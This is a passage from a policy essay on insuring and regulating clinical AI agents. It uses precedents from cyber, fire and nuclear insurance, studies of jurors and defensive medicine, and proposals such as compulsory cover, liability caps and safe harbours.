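Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They also broadly agree on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. CSIS goes further, saying that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. But the same paper says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what policyholders were doing.

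Both could be partly right. An external scan can find an unprotected server, but not an employee who shares a password. A requirement can also spread across an industry before anyone knows how much it helps.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have their losses under control, but this is weak evidence that companies are safer. American insurers paid out roughly two-thirds of their premiums on standalone cyber policies in 2021 and less than half in 2022. The price rises after the ransomware losses could explain the whole drop. If an insurer that collects $100 million and pays $66 million in claims raises its prices by 50% and pays the same claims, the share it pays out falls from 66% to 44%.

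Even if ransomware attacks fell, insurance might not be the reason. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted some ransomware gangs, and police broke up others. Insurers raised deductibles and turned away some of the riskiest customers, which reduces their claims without preventing attacks.

A better test would compare companies that had to add a safeguard to renew their policies with similar companies that already had it. If attacks fell more in the first group, the requirement probably worked. Neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff offer such a comparison. Insurers' demands after 2020 probably led some companies to adopt useful precautions they would otherwise have put off, but nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented.

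Even if Trout is right, the timing is discouraging for AI, because cyber insurers began to demand better security only after very large losses, many years after they started selling cover. Trout agrees that AI insurers need to start with better monitoring and compulsory standards.

### Fire codes and fuel tanks

Fire insurers had more success, with a lot of help from governments. According to Trout, Philadelphia's insurers encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment as the city grew in the 1700s. A brick house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all the protection.

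American fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes many of the country's model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. CSIS explains that insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces its code and charge more where enforcement is lax. Because a public inspector checks the building, the owner cannot avoid the check by switching insurers. Cyber insurers never solved the problem of customers switching to avoid checks.

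It is difficult to say how many fires insurers prevented, because cities also gained piped water, professional fire brigades and electric light in place of open flames, and any of these could have reduced losses without insurers.

The best statistical evidence comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. American states require owners to show that they can pay to clean up a leak, and many set up public funds that charged every owner about the same. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for older and riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin and colleagues, 2011) found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%.

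The study shows that risk-priced insurance can prevent more accidents than flat-rate insurance, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. Fuel tanks also suit insurers unusually well, because an underwriter can easily check a tank's age and construction, and neither changes quickly.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, private companies did not want to build nuclear power stations without protection from ruinous claims, and no insurer could cover the worst possible accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability at $560 million. Insurers pooled their money to provide $60 million of cover, and the government promised the other $500 million.

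Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. The scheme now has two layers:

- The operator of each site buys about $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
- If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This brings the total to about $16 billion.

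The operators owe nothing above that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any further damages. The same cover compensates victims no matter who was at fault, so they do not have to wait while the operator and its suppliers argue over who should pay. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures the operators' own property.

The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of its competitors. Insurers have a similar interest, so they inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers part of the credit.

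It is unclear how much insurers contributed to nuclear safety, because nuclear power also has one of the strictest public regulators in the United States. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the government tightened its rules and the operators set up their own body to inspect each other's plants. Insurers reinforced this system, but nobody can observe how safe American nuclear plants would have been with insurers alone.

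Trout's other evidence concerns pricing. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report put it at once in 20,000. He says the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude and the government's was not. American reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island melted down. The chance of an accident by then was about 71% if the insurers were right and 2.5% if the government was, but it was still 12% if the true rate was one in 4,000. The accident is therefore good evidence against the government's figure but only weak evidence for the insurers'.

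### Which cases most resemble AI agents?

The table ranks the cases by how closely they resemble AI agents. The order is a judgement and would change for an agent that does something very different from prescribing.

| Case | Data on losses | Speed of change | Who buys cover | Correlated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI agents, for comparison* | Few claims, but detailed logs | Months | Many deployers, few developers | High |
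| 1. Cyber | Patchy, and often kept secret | Months | Many companies | High |
| 2. Anaesthesia | Detailed claims files | Years | Many doctors, through hospitals | Low |
| 3. Nuclear power | Very few accidents | Decades | A few operators | Moderate |
| 4. Fire | Plentiful | Decades | Nearly every building owner | High within a city |
| 5. Lawyers, police and fuel tanks | Moderate to good | Years to decades | Many firms, towns and owners | Mostly low |

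Cyber insurance comes first because its risks, like those of AI agents, change within months and can hit many policyholders at once. The data differ more, since an agent's logs may record what a hacked company would keep quiet. The cause of harm also differs, because a ransomware gang looks for a way around each new safeguard, while a drug interaction stays the same once an agent can detect it. A precaution that works for a clinical agent should therefore keep working until someone changes the software, unless hackers can manipulate the agent. An underwriter can test the precaution again after each software change.

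A prescribing agent resembles a ventilator in 1985 in that the harm is physical, doctors know what causes it, and an alarm or a call to a clinician can often prevent it. Anaesthetists made anaesthesia safer partly because their insurer let them read the claims files, whereas lawyers often kept the equivalent evidence from cyber insurers. An insurer could make similar evidence available by requiring a telehealth company to keep its agent's logs and share the details of serious errors.

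Nuclear power is a poor precedent for insuring a clinic that buys an AI agent, but a better one for insuring the few companies that develop the underlying models. Those companies are few enough to insure and inspect each other, and an accident at one could damage them all. But their models change much faster than reactors do, so an annual inspection would soon be out of date.

All these comparisons apply only if insurers cover AI. Baker and Swedloff also looked at guns, where liability policies exclude most of the claims that might have given insurers a reason to reduce violence. Insurers did almost nothing to make guns safer, and an insurer that excludes AI losses has just as little reason to prevent them.

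## How can fear of claims distort the supervision of AI?

An insurer that covers AI losses wants fewer claims, which isn't quite the same as wanting fewer injuries. If a doctor orders an unnecessary scan that makes her easier to defend, her malpractice insurer may save money, while the patient or a health insurer pays. If a clinic turns away a difficult patient, he will rarely have anything to sue over, even if he gets worse. An insurer's rules about AI can likewise reduce claims without preventing injuries, and so can a doctor's decisions when she bases them on what she guesses a jury would think of her.

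### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Very few juries have heard a case about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to imagine that they are jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered permanent brain damage, and the other had lung cancer and died. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either missed the problem too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

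The results for the brain bleed were as follows:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which 78.7% of participants sided with the patient in the lung cancer case when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

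These participants may not have been unfair. The AI had flagged a real bleed, and a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning may deserve more blame than one who never received it. However, jurors only see the warnings that turned out to be right. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90 of those 100 bleeds but also 5% of the healthy scans. It raises 585 flags, of which 495 are false alarms. A radiologist who looks again and dismisses a flag will usually be right, but nobody sues over a false alarm that she correctly dismissed.

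Participants in the experiment also never judged the opposite mistake, where a radiologist believes a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a risky biopsy. And a real trial would include experts from both sides, who might explain the error rate without the jurors having to ask.

An older experiment measured how people judge doctors who follow bad advice as well as doctors who reject good advice. In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed a sample of American adults a case about a woman with ovarian cancer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues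 repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
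| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, doctors whose decision matched the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice. Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's score by only 0.68 points. Lawyers had expected the standard dose to matter more, because malpractice law has traditionally favoured customary care.

By 2023 the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points to the average rating. The public may have become less impressed by AI, though the two surveys worded the question differently and each excluded a large share of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Every average in 2023 was above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant thought a careful doctor could have made any of the four decisions. Overruling AI seems to weaken a doctor's defence without making it hopeless.

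Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they still rated a colleague who accepted the AI's standard advice higher (6.03 on average) than one who rejected it (5.31). Replacing jurors with experts might therefore not remove the penalty for disagreeing with AI. But these ratings are not verdicts, and they all come from one story about one drug.

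### Following the AI, or never consulting it

A radiologist who knows about these experiments has a reason to act on an AI's flag even if she thinks it is wrong. Respondents to a survey on emergency telemedicine, described in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, worried that doctors would avoid disagreeing with AI for fear of the legal consequences. Doctors' behaviour depends on what they think a court would do, and a court might be more forgiving than they expect. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor has no legal duty to follow an AI merely because it is more accurate on average. Such a duty would also depend on whether regulators and the hospital had approved the system, whether it suited the patient, and whether the doctor could interpret its output.

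A radiologist could also avoid the problem by not using AI. Bernstein says that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for her than missing it without AI.

That comparison makes avoiding AI look more attractive than it is, because the AI also helps the radiologist miss fewer bleeds. Suppose she would miss 100 bleeds working alone, and every patient sues. At the experiment's rates, she would lose 56 cases. Suppose instead that an AI flags 80 of those bleeds and she acts on only half of the flags. She still misses 40 flagged bleeds and loses about 29 of those cases. She also misses the 20 bleeds that the AI missed and loses 10 of those cases, for a total of 39. She would have to ignore more than 63 of the 80 correct flags before she lost more cases with the AI than without it. An insurer that discouraged radiologists from using a good AI for fear of the "AI penalty" would probably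 pay more claims.

The law may push doctors away from AI at first and towards it later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that using medical AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. Mushinski and Zahran found a similar pattern with vaginal births after a caesarean section, according to Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026). They compared American states that judged doctors by national custom with states that used local custom, between 1990 and 2002. Where national custom set the standard, doctors were slower to adopt the practice before it became customary and quicker afterwards. If AI follows the same course, doctors who now hesitate to rely on it may become reluctant to overrule it once its use is customary.

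Fear of claims can also affect what doctors write down. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that they record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, with a reason other than that the software gave it. Such notes would help a hospital find out who tends to be right when doctors and AI disagree. But a patient's lawyer could also learn from them that the AI had raised a warning, so a nervous doctor may prefer to leave the disagreement out, much as lawyers keep findings out of reports on cyberattacks. The worry is becoming less theoretical, since NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which the use of AI was a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in the review.

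### What defensive medicine costs

Economists use the term "defensive medicine" for changes doctors make to a patient's care to protect themselves from lawsuits. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) distinguishes the positive kind, such as ordering tests the patient doesn't need, from the negative kind, such as avoiding risky procedures. With AI, a clinic would practice the positive kind by ordering a follow-up scan every time an agent flags something, and the negative kind by refusing to use an agent or turning away patients the agent marks as high-risk.

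The best evidence that defensive medicine exists comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty soldiers treated at a military hospital cannot sue for negligence, but their families can sue over care at the same hospital, and everyone can sue over care at a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate how doctors behave when a patient cannot sue.

Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers' hospital stays cost $9,000 on base and $10,000 off it, while their relatives' stays cost $9,500 on base and $10,000 off it. Care on base is $500 cheaper even for the relatives, who can sue, so immunity can explain only the other $500 of the $1,000 difference for soldiers. As a second test, Frakes and Gruber studied what happened when hospitals on some bases closed and soldiers had to go elsewhere for care, which gave them the right to sue.

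Both methods suggested that immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, adds that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, but they call their evidence on spending suggestive and their evidence on health inconclusive. Military doctors are more likely than other American doctors to earn a salary, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. One of the two researchers thinks the effect on American health spending is limited, according to an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

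Smaller changes in the law have less predictable effects on testing. After reviewing more than 100 findings, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off. But the evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed, and one study found that caps increased spending on imaging for older Americans. Doctors may care more about going to court than about the size of the award, and a cap limits only the award, whereas military immunity removes the lawsuit.

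Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, linked lawsuits to health insurance records in one Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, and their patients did no better. Doctors responded about as strongly when the hospital won as when it lost, and far more strongly when someone violently attacked a colleague. Fear and stress therefore seem to have mattered more than money.

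This limits how much an insurer can calm doctors by offering to pay. An insurer can even prolong the problem. The Chinese doctors returned to normal within ten weeks, but if an insurer reacts to the first big AI lawsuit by requiring a second scan after every flag, its rule could last for years. In the example of the 585 flags, the insurer would save money on any bleed that the extra scans caught, but it would not pay for the 495 scans of healthy patients or for any harm those scans did.

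### What a doctor's signature adds

Many indemnity providers want a clinician to check an AI's work or make the final decision. Malpractice insurers have reasons for preferring this that have little to do with safety. They already know how to price a doctor's negligence, and the claim clearly fits the policy. The clinician's sign-off also gives everyone else a person to blame. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Because people see the doctor as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator", in the researchers' words (quoted by Bettelheim).

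Consider again the telehealth company whose agent makes 50 serious errors in a million consultations a year. It could use doctors in either of two ways:

- A doctor signs every renewal and spends 20 seconds on each, which takes about 5,600 hours a year. If the doctors catch one serious error in five, they prevent 10 and put their names to the other 40.
- Doctors spend six minutes on each of the 50,000 patients who report a new medicine, which takes 5,000 hours. In the earlier pricing example, those patients accounted for 40% of serious errors, or 20 of the 50. If the doctors catch three-quarters of them, they prevent 15.

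The targeted review takes less time and prevents more injuries. But it leaves 30 errors that no doctor has seen, and the company's insurer would have to defend any resulting claims alone. If a different insurer covers the doctors, the company's insurer may prefer a doctor's signature on every renewal, because it can then ask the doctors' insurer to share the cost of every claim. One insurer that covered both the company and its doctors would have more reason to choose the targeted review.

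The figure of one in five is invented, but experiments suggest that doctors often miss AI errors even with more time. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and zero in the last ten.

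Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, though the recordings had not become harder to judge unaided. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. Some participants had to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which ought to make people think for themselves. It didn't help, and this group did worse than the others in the last block.

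In experiments described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as especially responsive to a treatment. Doctors gave those patients the treatment more often, and most failed to learn from the results that the label was wrong, even when the treatment worked for nobody. The reviewer's experience may also matter. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions made less experienced doctors more accurate but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of that gain.

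An insurer could sensibly require doctors to double-check AI results because doing so helps win cases, without knowing whether it prevents any injuries. Bettelheim reports that in later work, Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk and make jurors more likely to think that she had met her duty of care. Schlicker's participants who judged each recording both before and after seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate for doing so. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different.

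### The case for keeping a reviewer

Schlicker's results also contain the best defence of human review. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, and participants overruled it in more than half of the cases. They also did better than the AI alone in the two middle blocks. The experiment withheld nearly everything else a doctor would normally know about the patient, which may have made errors harder to catch, although real clinics add fatigue and time pressure.

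Having a reviewer also keeps a person answerable, which would have made Anna's claim much simpler. A doctor who may have to explain a decision has some reason to think about it first, but this helps only if she has the time and the patient's record. If she has 20 seconds and a summary that the agent wrote, she can be sued for missing the interaction even though she could hardly have found it.

Patients like having a clinician involved, but an AI that performs at least as well as a specialist can matter more to them. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a choice experiment in which a clinician's presence made people about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. The increase was about 25 points for an AI that performed as well as a specialist and about 33 points for one that performed better.

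Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share accountability with doctors, because they can monitor thousands of cases at once. This seems right for gradual failures. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day has little chance of noticing that an AI's error rate has doubled, but a simple chart of the results might show it within a week. Doctors would then need to review only the cases where they have information the software lacks.

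### When the agent is better than the reviewer

Supervision can also be too strict. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that autonomous AI may soon provide better care than doctors at some tasks. According to Medical Economics, they wrote that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that Emanuel's group expects autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030, and notes that liability rules still assume a supervising human.

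Reviewers also overrule correct AI answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. In the first block of Schlicker's study, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it 81%.

Review therefore works rather like insurance. On Schlicker's figures, it lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points while the AI works well, but raises it by 58 points when the AI is always wrong. It would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were in that broken state more than about 13% of the time, and a competent company would surely switch off such a system much sooner. The figures come from one small experiment, but an insurer with better data could use the same calculation to decide when to stop requiring a signature.

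The insurer may have little reason to do that sum. In the earlier example, doctors make 500 dangerous mistakes in a million renewals and an agent makes 200. If 4% of these mistakes lead to a claim of $400,000, moving all the renewals to the agent cuts claims from 20 to 8. But an insurer that covers only the agent pays for the 8 claims, and the doctors' insurers keep the savings from the 12 that never happen. If the agent's insurer charges a flat yearly premium, it can save $1.6 million by limiting the agent to half the renewals. Doctors then take back the other half, and dangerous mistakes rise from 200 to 350.

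A premium for each renewal would mostly solve this, because the insurer would earn more as the agent did more. An insurer that covered doctors as well as agents would also notice the 12 missing claims. Yet even that insurer could prefer the more dangerous option if patients were more likely to sue over an agent's mistake than a doctor's, for example because the agent's logs made mistakes easier to discover. If 12% of the agent's mistakes led to claims, the insurer would face 24 claims over the agent's mistakes, compared with 20 over the doctors', even though the agent made 300 fewer mistakes.

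A malpractice insurer gains little when an AI agent reaches people who would otherwise go without care. If a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor's signature and then has a stroke, he is unlikely to sue over the delay.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the *JAMA* essay that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. This is a fair objection to replacing a doctor who manages several illnesses at once, but it is less convincing for a narrow task such as renewing a stable prescription, where researchers can count the mistakes.

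### How to tell whether insurers restrict AI too much

No insurer is known to have restricted an agent that had proved safer than the clinicians it would replace, but insurers' conditions are mostly secret, so such a case could easily go unnoticed. The most direct test would be to assign renewals at random either to the agent alone or to the agent with a doctor's sign-off, and count the injuries in each group. Researchers would need about 1.1 million renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dangerous mistakes from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000.

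Reviewing cases in which a doctor overruled the agent would give an answer much sooner. Independent specialists could judge which decision was right without knowing which came from the software. If the doctors' changes introduced more serious mistakes than they removed, the sign-off would be making patients less safe. Doctronic already reports cases in which its AI and a doctor disagreed, so Utah could ask for this analysis. Researchers would also need to follow the patients who waited for a signature or went without treatment, since malpractice files would not include them.

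If an insurer kept demanding a doctor's signature after seeing such results, it would probably be protecting itself at patients' expense, especially if insurers that covered both doctors and agents had dropped the requirement. It could still have a good reason, because a year of excellent results is weak evidence of how the next software update will perform. An insurer that could lose 14 years' premiums to one bad update may want a doctor to keep signing off, even if her involvement makes results slightly worse in an average year.

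## Should the law require AI insurance, cap liability or protect clinicians?

Insurers' power over AI agents depends partly on the law. A telehealth company that is legally required to have insurance can operate only if an insurer agrees to cover it, but the company would hardly need insurance if the law stopped most patients from suing. The main proposals would also change who compensates a patient like Anna and who has a reason to prevent further injuries.

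| Legal choice | Who pays the injured person | Who gains a reason to take care | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The company's insurer, if the company is liable | The insurer, and the company if its premium reflects its care | Insurers may refuse to sell |
| Extra damages for near-disasters | The developer | Developers of the most dangerous systems | Courts must guess how close the disaster was |
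| Cap on damages | The company up to the cap, and the patient bears the rest | Nobody | The worst injured lose most |
| Safe harbour for certified AI | Often nobody | Companies that want the certificate | A lenient certifier can defeat good claims |
| Legal shield for doctors | The developer or hospital, if liable | Developers and hospitals | Some patients may have nobody to sue |
| Insurer pays first | The insurer, whoever was at fault | The insurer and anyone it can recover from | AI injuries are hard to tell from illness |
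| No-fault fund | The fund, from a levy | Nobody, if the levy is flat | Careless companies pay no more than careful ones |

### Where the law stands

Motor vehicles aside, no general law in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to require a company to insure an AI agent. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI's harmful output. The directive would not have required insurance, but the Commission would have had to consider five years later whether to require it. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it that July, according to CSIS.

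Patients can still use the EU's new product liability rules, so the withdrawal matters more to people with purely financial losses, such as clients of an AI legal adviser. But the new rules may not help patients much. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the rules keep the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

In the United States, the clearest proposals to require insurance are the Cicero Institute's model bill and Iowa's early draft of it. Federal proposals focus on liability and audits. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and a discussion draft from March 2026 would impose a duty of care on developers, as Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* explains. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors.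 Baker Donelson and CSIS do not mention a duty to insure in any of the three.

Liability bills still affect insurers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer that never has to pay claims has no reason to inspect its policyholders, so a law that required cover without making claims possible would mostly produce insurance certificates, with little inspection behind them.

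### Trout's broad and narrow mandates

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. In the broad version, many developers and deployers must carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, and insurers may add exclusions. He expects several insurers to compete for this business, do little research and wait to learn the risk from claims. The insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives. He concludes that such a law would do little, if anything, to reduce harm.

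That verdict leaves out compensation. If the telehealth company has no money, a compulsory policy may be the only way Anna gets paid, even if it never makes the agent safer. But the required limit would make more sense if it rose with the number of patients. Trout puts typical technology errors and omissions premiums at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, so $100 million of cover might cost $300,000 to $3 million a year, which a small clinic with one agent could not pay.

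Trout prefers a narrow mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, which could not be its own captive insurer. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at roughly 6–10% of the limit a year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did to insure their plants. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If the developers could not agree, he would have the government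 force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool in which they share a risk that none wants alone. Developers would probably pay more for cover from that pool than from a mutual.

Either body would have a monopoly, so a developer could not escape a safety demand by switching insurers. But a mutual would belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain, and they could agree to demand little of one another. Trout also sees a risk of weak standards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry, so a monopoly insurer can limit claims by keeping the industry's standards low. It would want the worst developer to catch up with the others, but would have less interest in research that showed they were all careless. Trout therefore wants strict liability alongside the mandate. He also accepts that governments might rely on the insurer and neglect their own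 expertise.

None of this would help Anna, because her injury is far too small for the narrow policy to cover. A country could adopt Trout's mandate for frontier developers and a separate, smaller mandate for clinical agents.

### Weil's extra damages

Even $2 billion would not cover the worst disasters. In a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system. He wants courts to charge developers for that risk earlier, while they can still pay, by adding punitive damages when an AI causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

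Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does $1 million of harm, but about one in 1,000 does $10 billion. If the developer could pay only $1 billion of that, $9 billion would go uncompensated, or $9 million for each of the 1,000 smaller failures. A court could make the developer bear the full expected cost of such failures by adding $9 million in punitive damages to the $1 million awarded for the harm in each small case.

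Nobody would know that the figure was 1 in 1,000. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a jury would have to choose between their estimates. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the punitive award should be $90 million. The US Supreme Court also seldom accepts punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Finally, the method depends on small accidents happening first.

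*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's 2024 article, also recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance for advanced AI. But some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states the extra $9 million would give the developer, but not its insurer, a reason to take care, and a developer with few assets might ignore it. A legislature that wanted both of Weil's reforms would have to let insurers cover these awards.

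### Caps and safe harbours

A cap on damages does the opposite by limiting what the company can lose. Suppose Anna's medical care and lost earnings come to $1.2 million and a jury awards another $800,000 for pain and suffering. If the law caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, she receives $1.45 million and bears the other $550,000 herself. A retired patient with the same brain damage has no lost earnings, so the cap removes a larger share of his award.

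Caps make losses more predictable, which could persuade a cautious insurer to sell cover. Research on doctors found that caps on damages for pain and suffering did not make care measurably worse. But doctors also have a licence and a reputation to protect, and a company that can rename its app may respond differently to a cap. Trout accepts a limit on frontier developers' liability if it is high enough, because he thinks that beyond some point more liability stops making developers more careful. His argument supports a cap in the billions much better than one of $250,000.

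Safe harbours protect a company that meets a standard. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that allows a voluntary pilot from July 2027, in which up to five state-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would check AI systems. A company whose AI passes can use the result as evidence in court. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in August, would go much further. As CSIS describes it, a court would presume that the company was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. A claimant could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had acted with intentional misconduct, materially misled the verifier, or concealed a serious risk discovered later.

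If Anna lived in Ohio and a verifier had approved the agent's prescribing, she would probably lose her case, even if she proved that the company had carelessly forgotten to update its drug database. The agent might be safer because the company had to pass the test, but the patients it still injured would pay for their own care.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose their own verifiers. He compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers shopped around for a good rating. He would require liability insurance instead, because insurers risk their own money. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and stop their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verifier model, paid for the CSIS paper. Those rules help,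 but a verifier that fails too many customers would still lose business. A state could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers itself.

Insurers are a less reliable alternative than Weil's comparison implies. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that insurers guaranteed complex financial products before the same crisis, making those products look safer, and then suffered heavy losses. CSIS argues that verifiers and insurers would work best together, since an insurer that relies on a certificate still has its own money at stake. Under Ohio's bill, the insurer would have much less at stake because the certificate would block most claims.

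### The AMA's proposed protection for doctors

The American Medical Association's November 2026 policy calls for legal protection for doctors who use AI as intended and compulsory insurance for AI companies. Bettelheim reports that the AMA believes an injured patient should have a claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of a malpractice claim against the doctor.

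The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints a 2019 policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and maintain medical liability insurance. A later policy in the same document would protect doctors who had no reason to know of concerns about a product's safety. Protection under the November version depends on how the doctor used the product, which may be easier to prove than what the doctor knew.

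Many developers intend a clinician to check every output, so a doctor who skipped one check might still lose the protection given for using a product "as intended" if that output was wrong. The law would also have to specify whether a doctor who checked an output but missed an obvious mistake had used the product as intended.

The shield could also leave a patient with nobody to sue. Suppose an AI and a radiologist both miss a brain bleed. The radiologist relies on the new law, and the developer argues that its software only advises and that she made the final decision. If both defences succeed, the developer's compulsory insurance pays nothing, because the developer is not liable. Similarly, Anna's best claim against the telehealth company may rest on the negligence of the doctor named on her prescription, and a badly drafted shield would block that claim.

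Legislators could avoid this by protecting a doctor only where the developer or hospital takes over her share of the liability. Doctors would then have less reason to check an AI's work, but malpractice law seems to have had little effect on the quality of care. Developers would have more reason to fix their products, and their insurers would become more important than the doctors' insurers.

Some AMA members want to stop autonomous prescribing altogether. A resolution submitted in March 2026 to the association's section for private practices asked it to draft model laws that would bar AI from replacing doctors in prescribing.

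### Britain's rule for self-driving vehicles

For automated vehicles, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already separates compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault.

1. A vehicle that is legally driving itself causes an accident.
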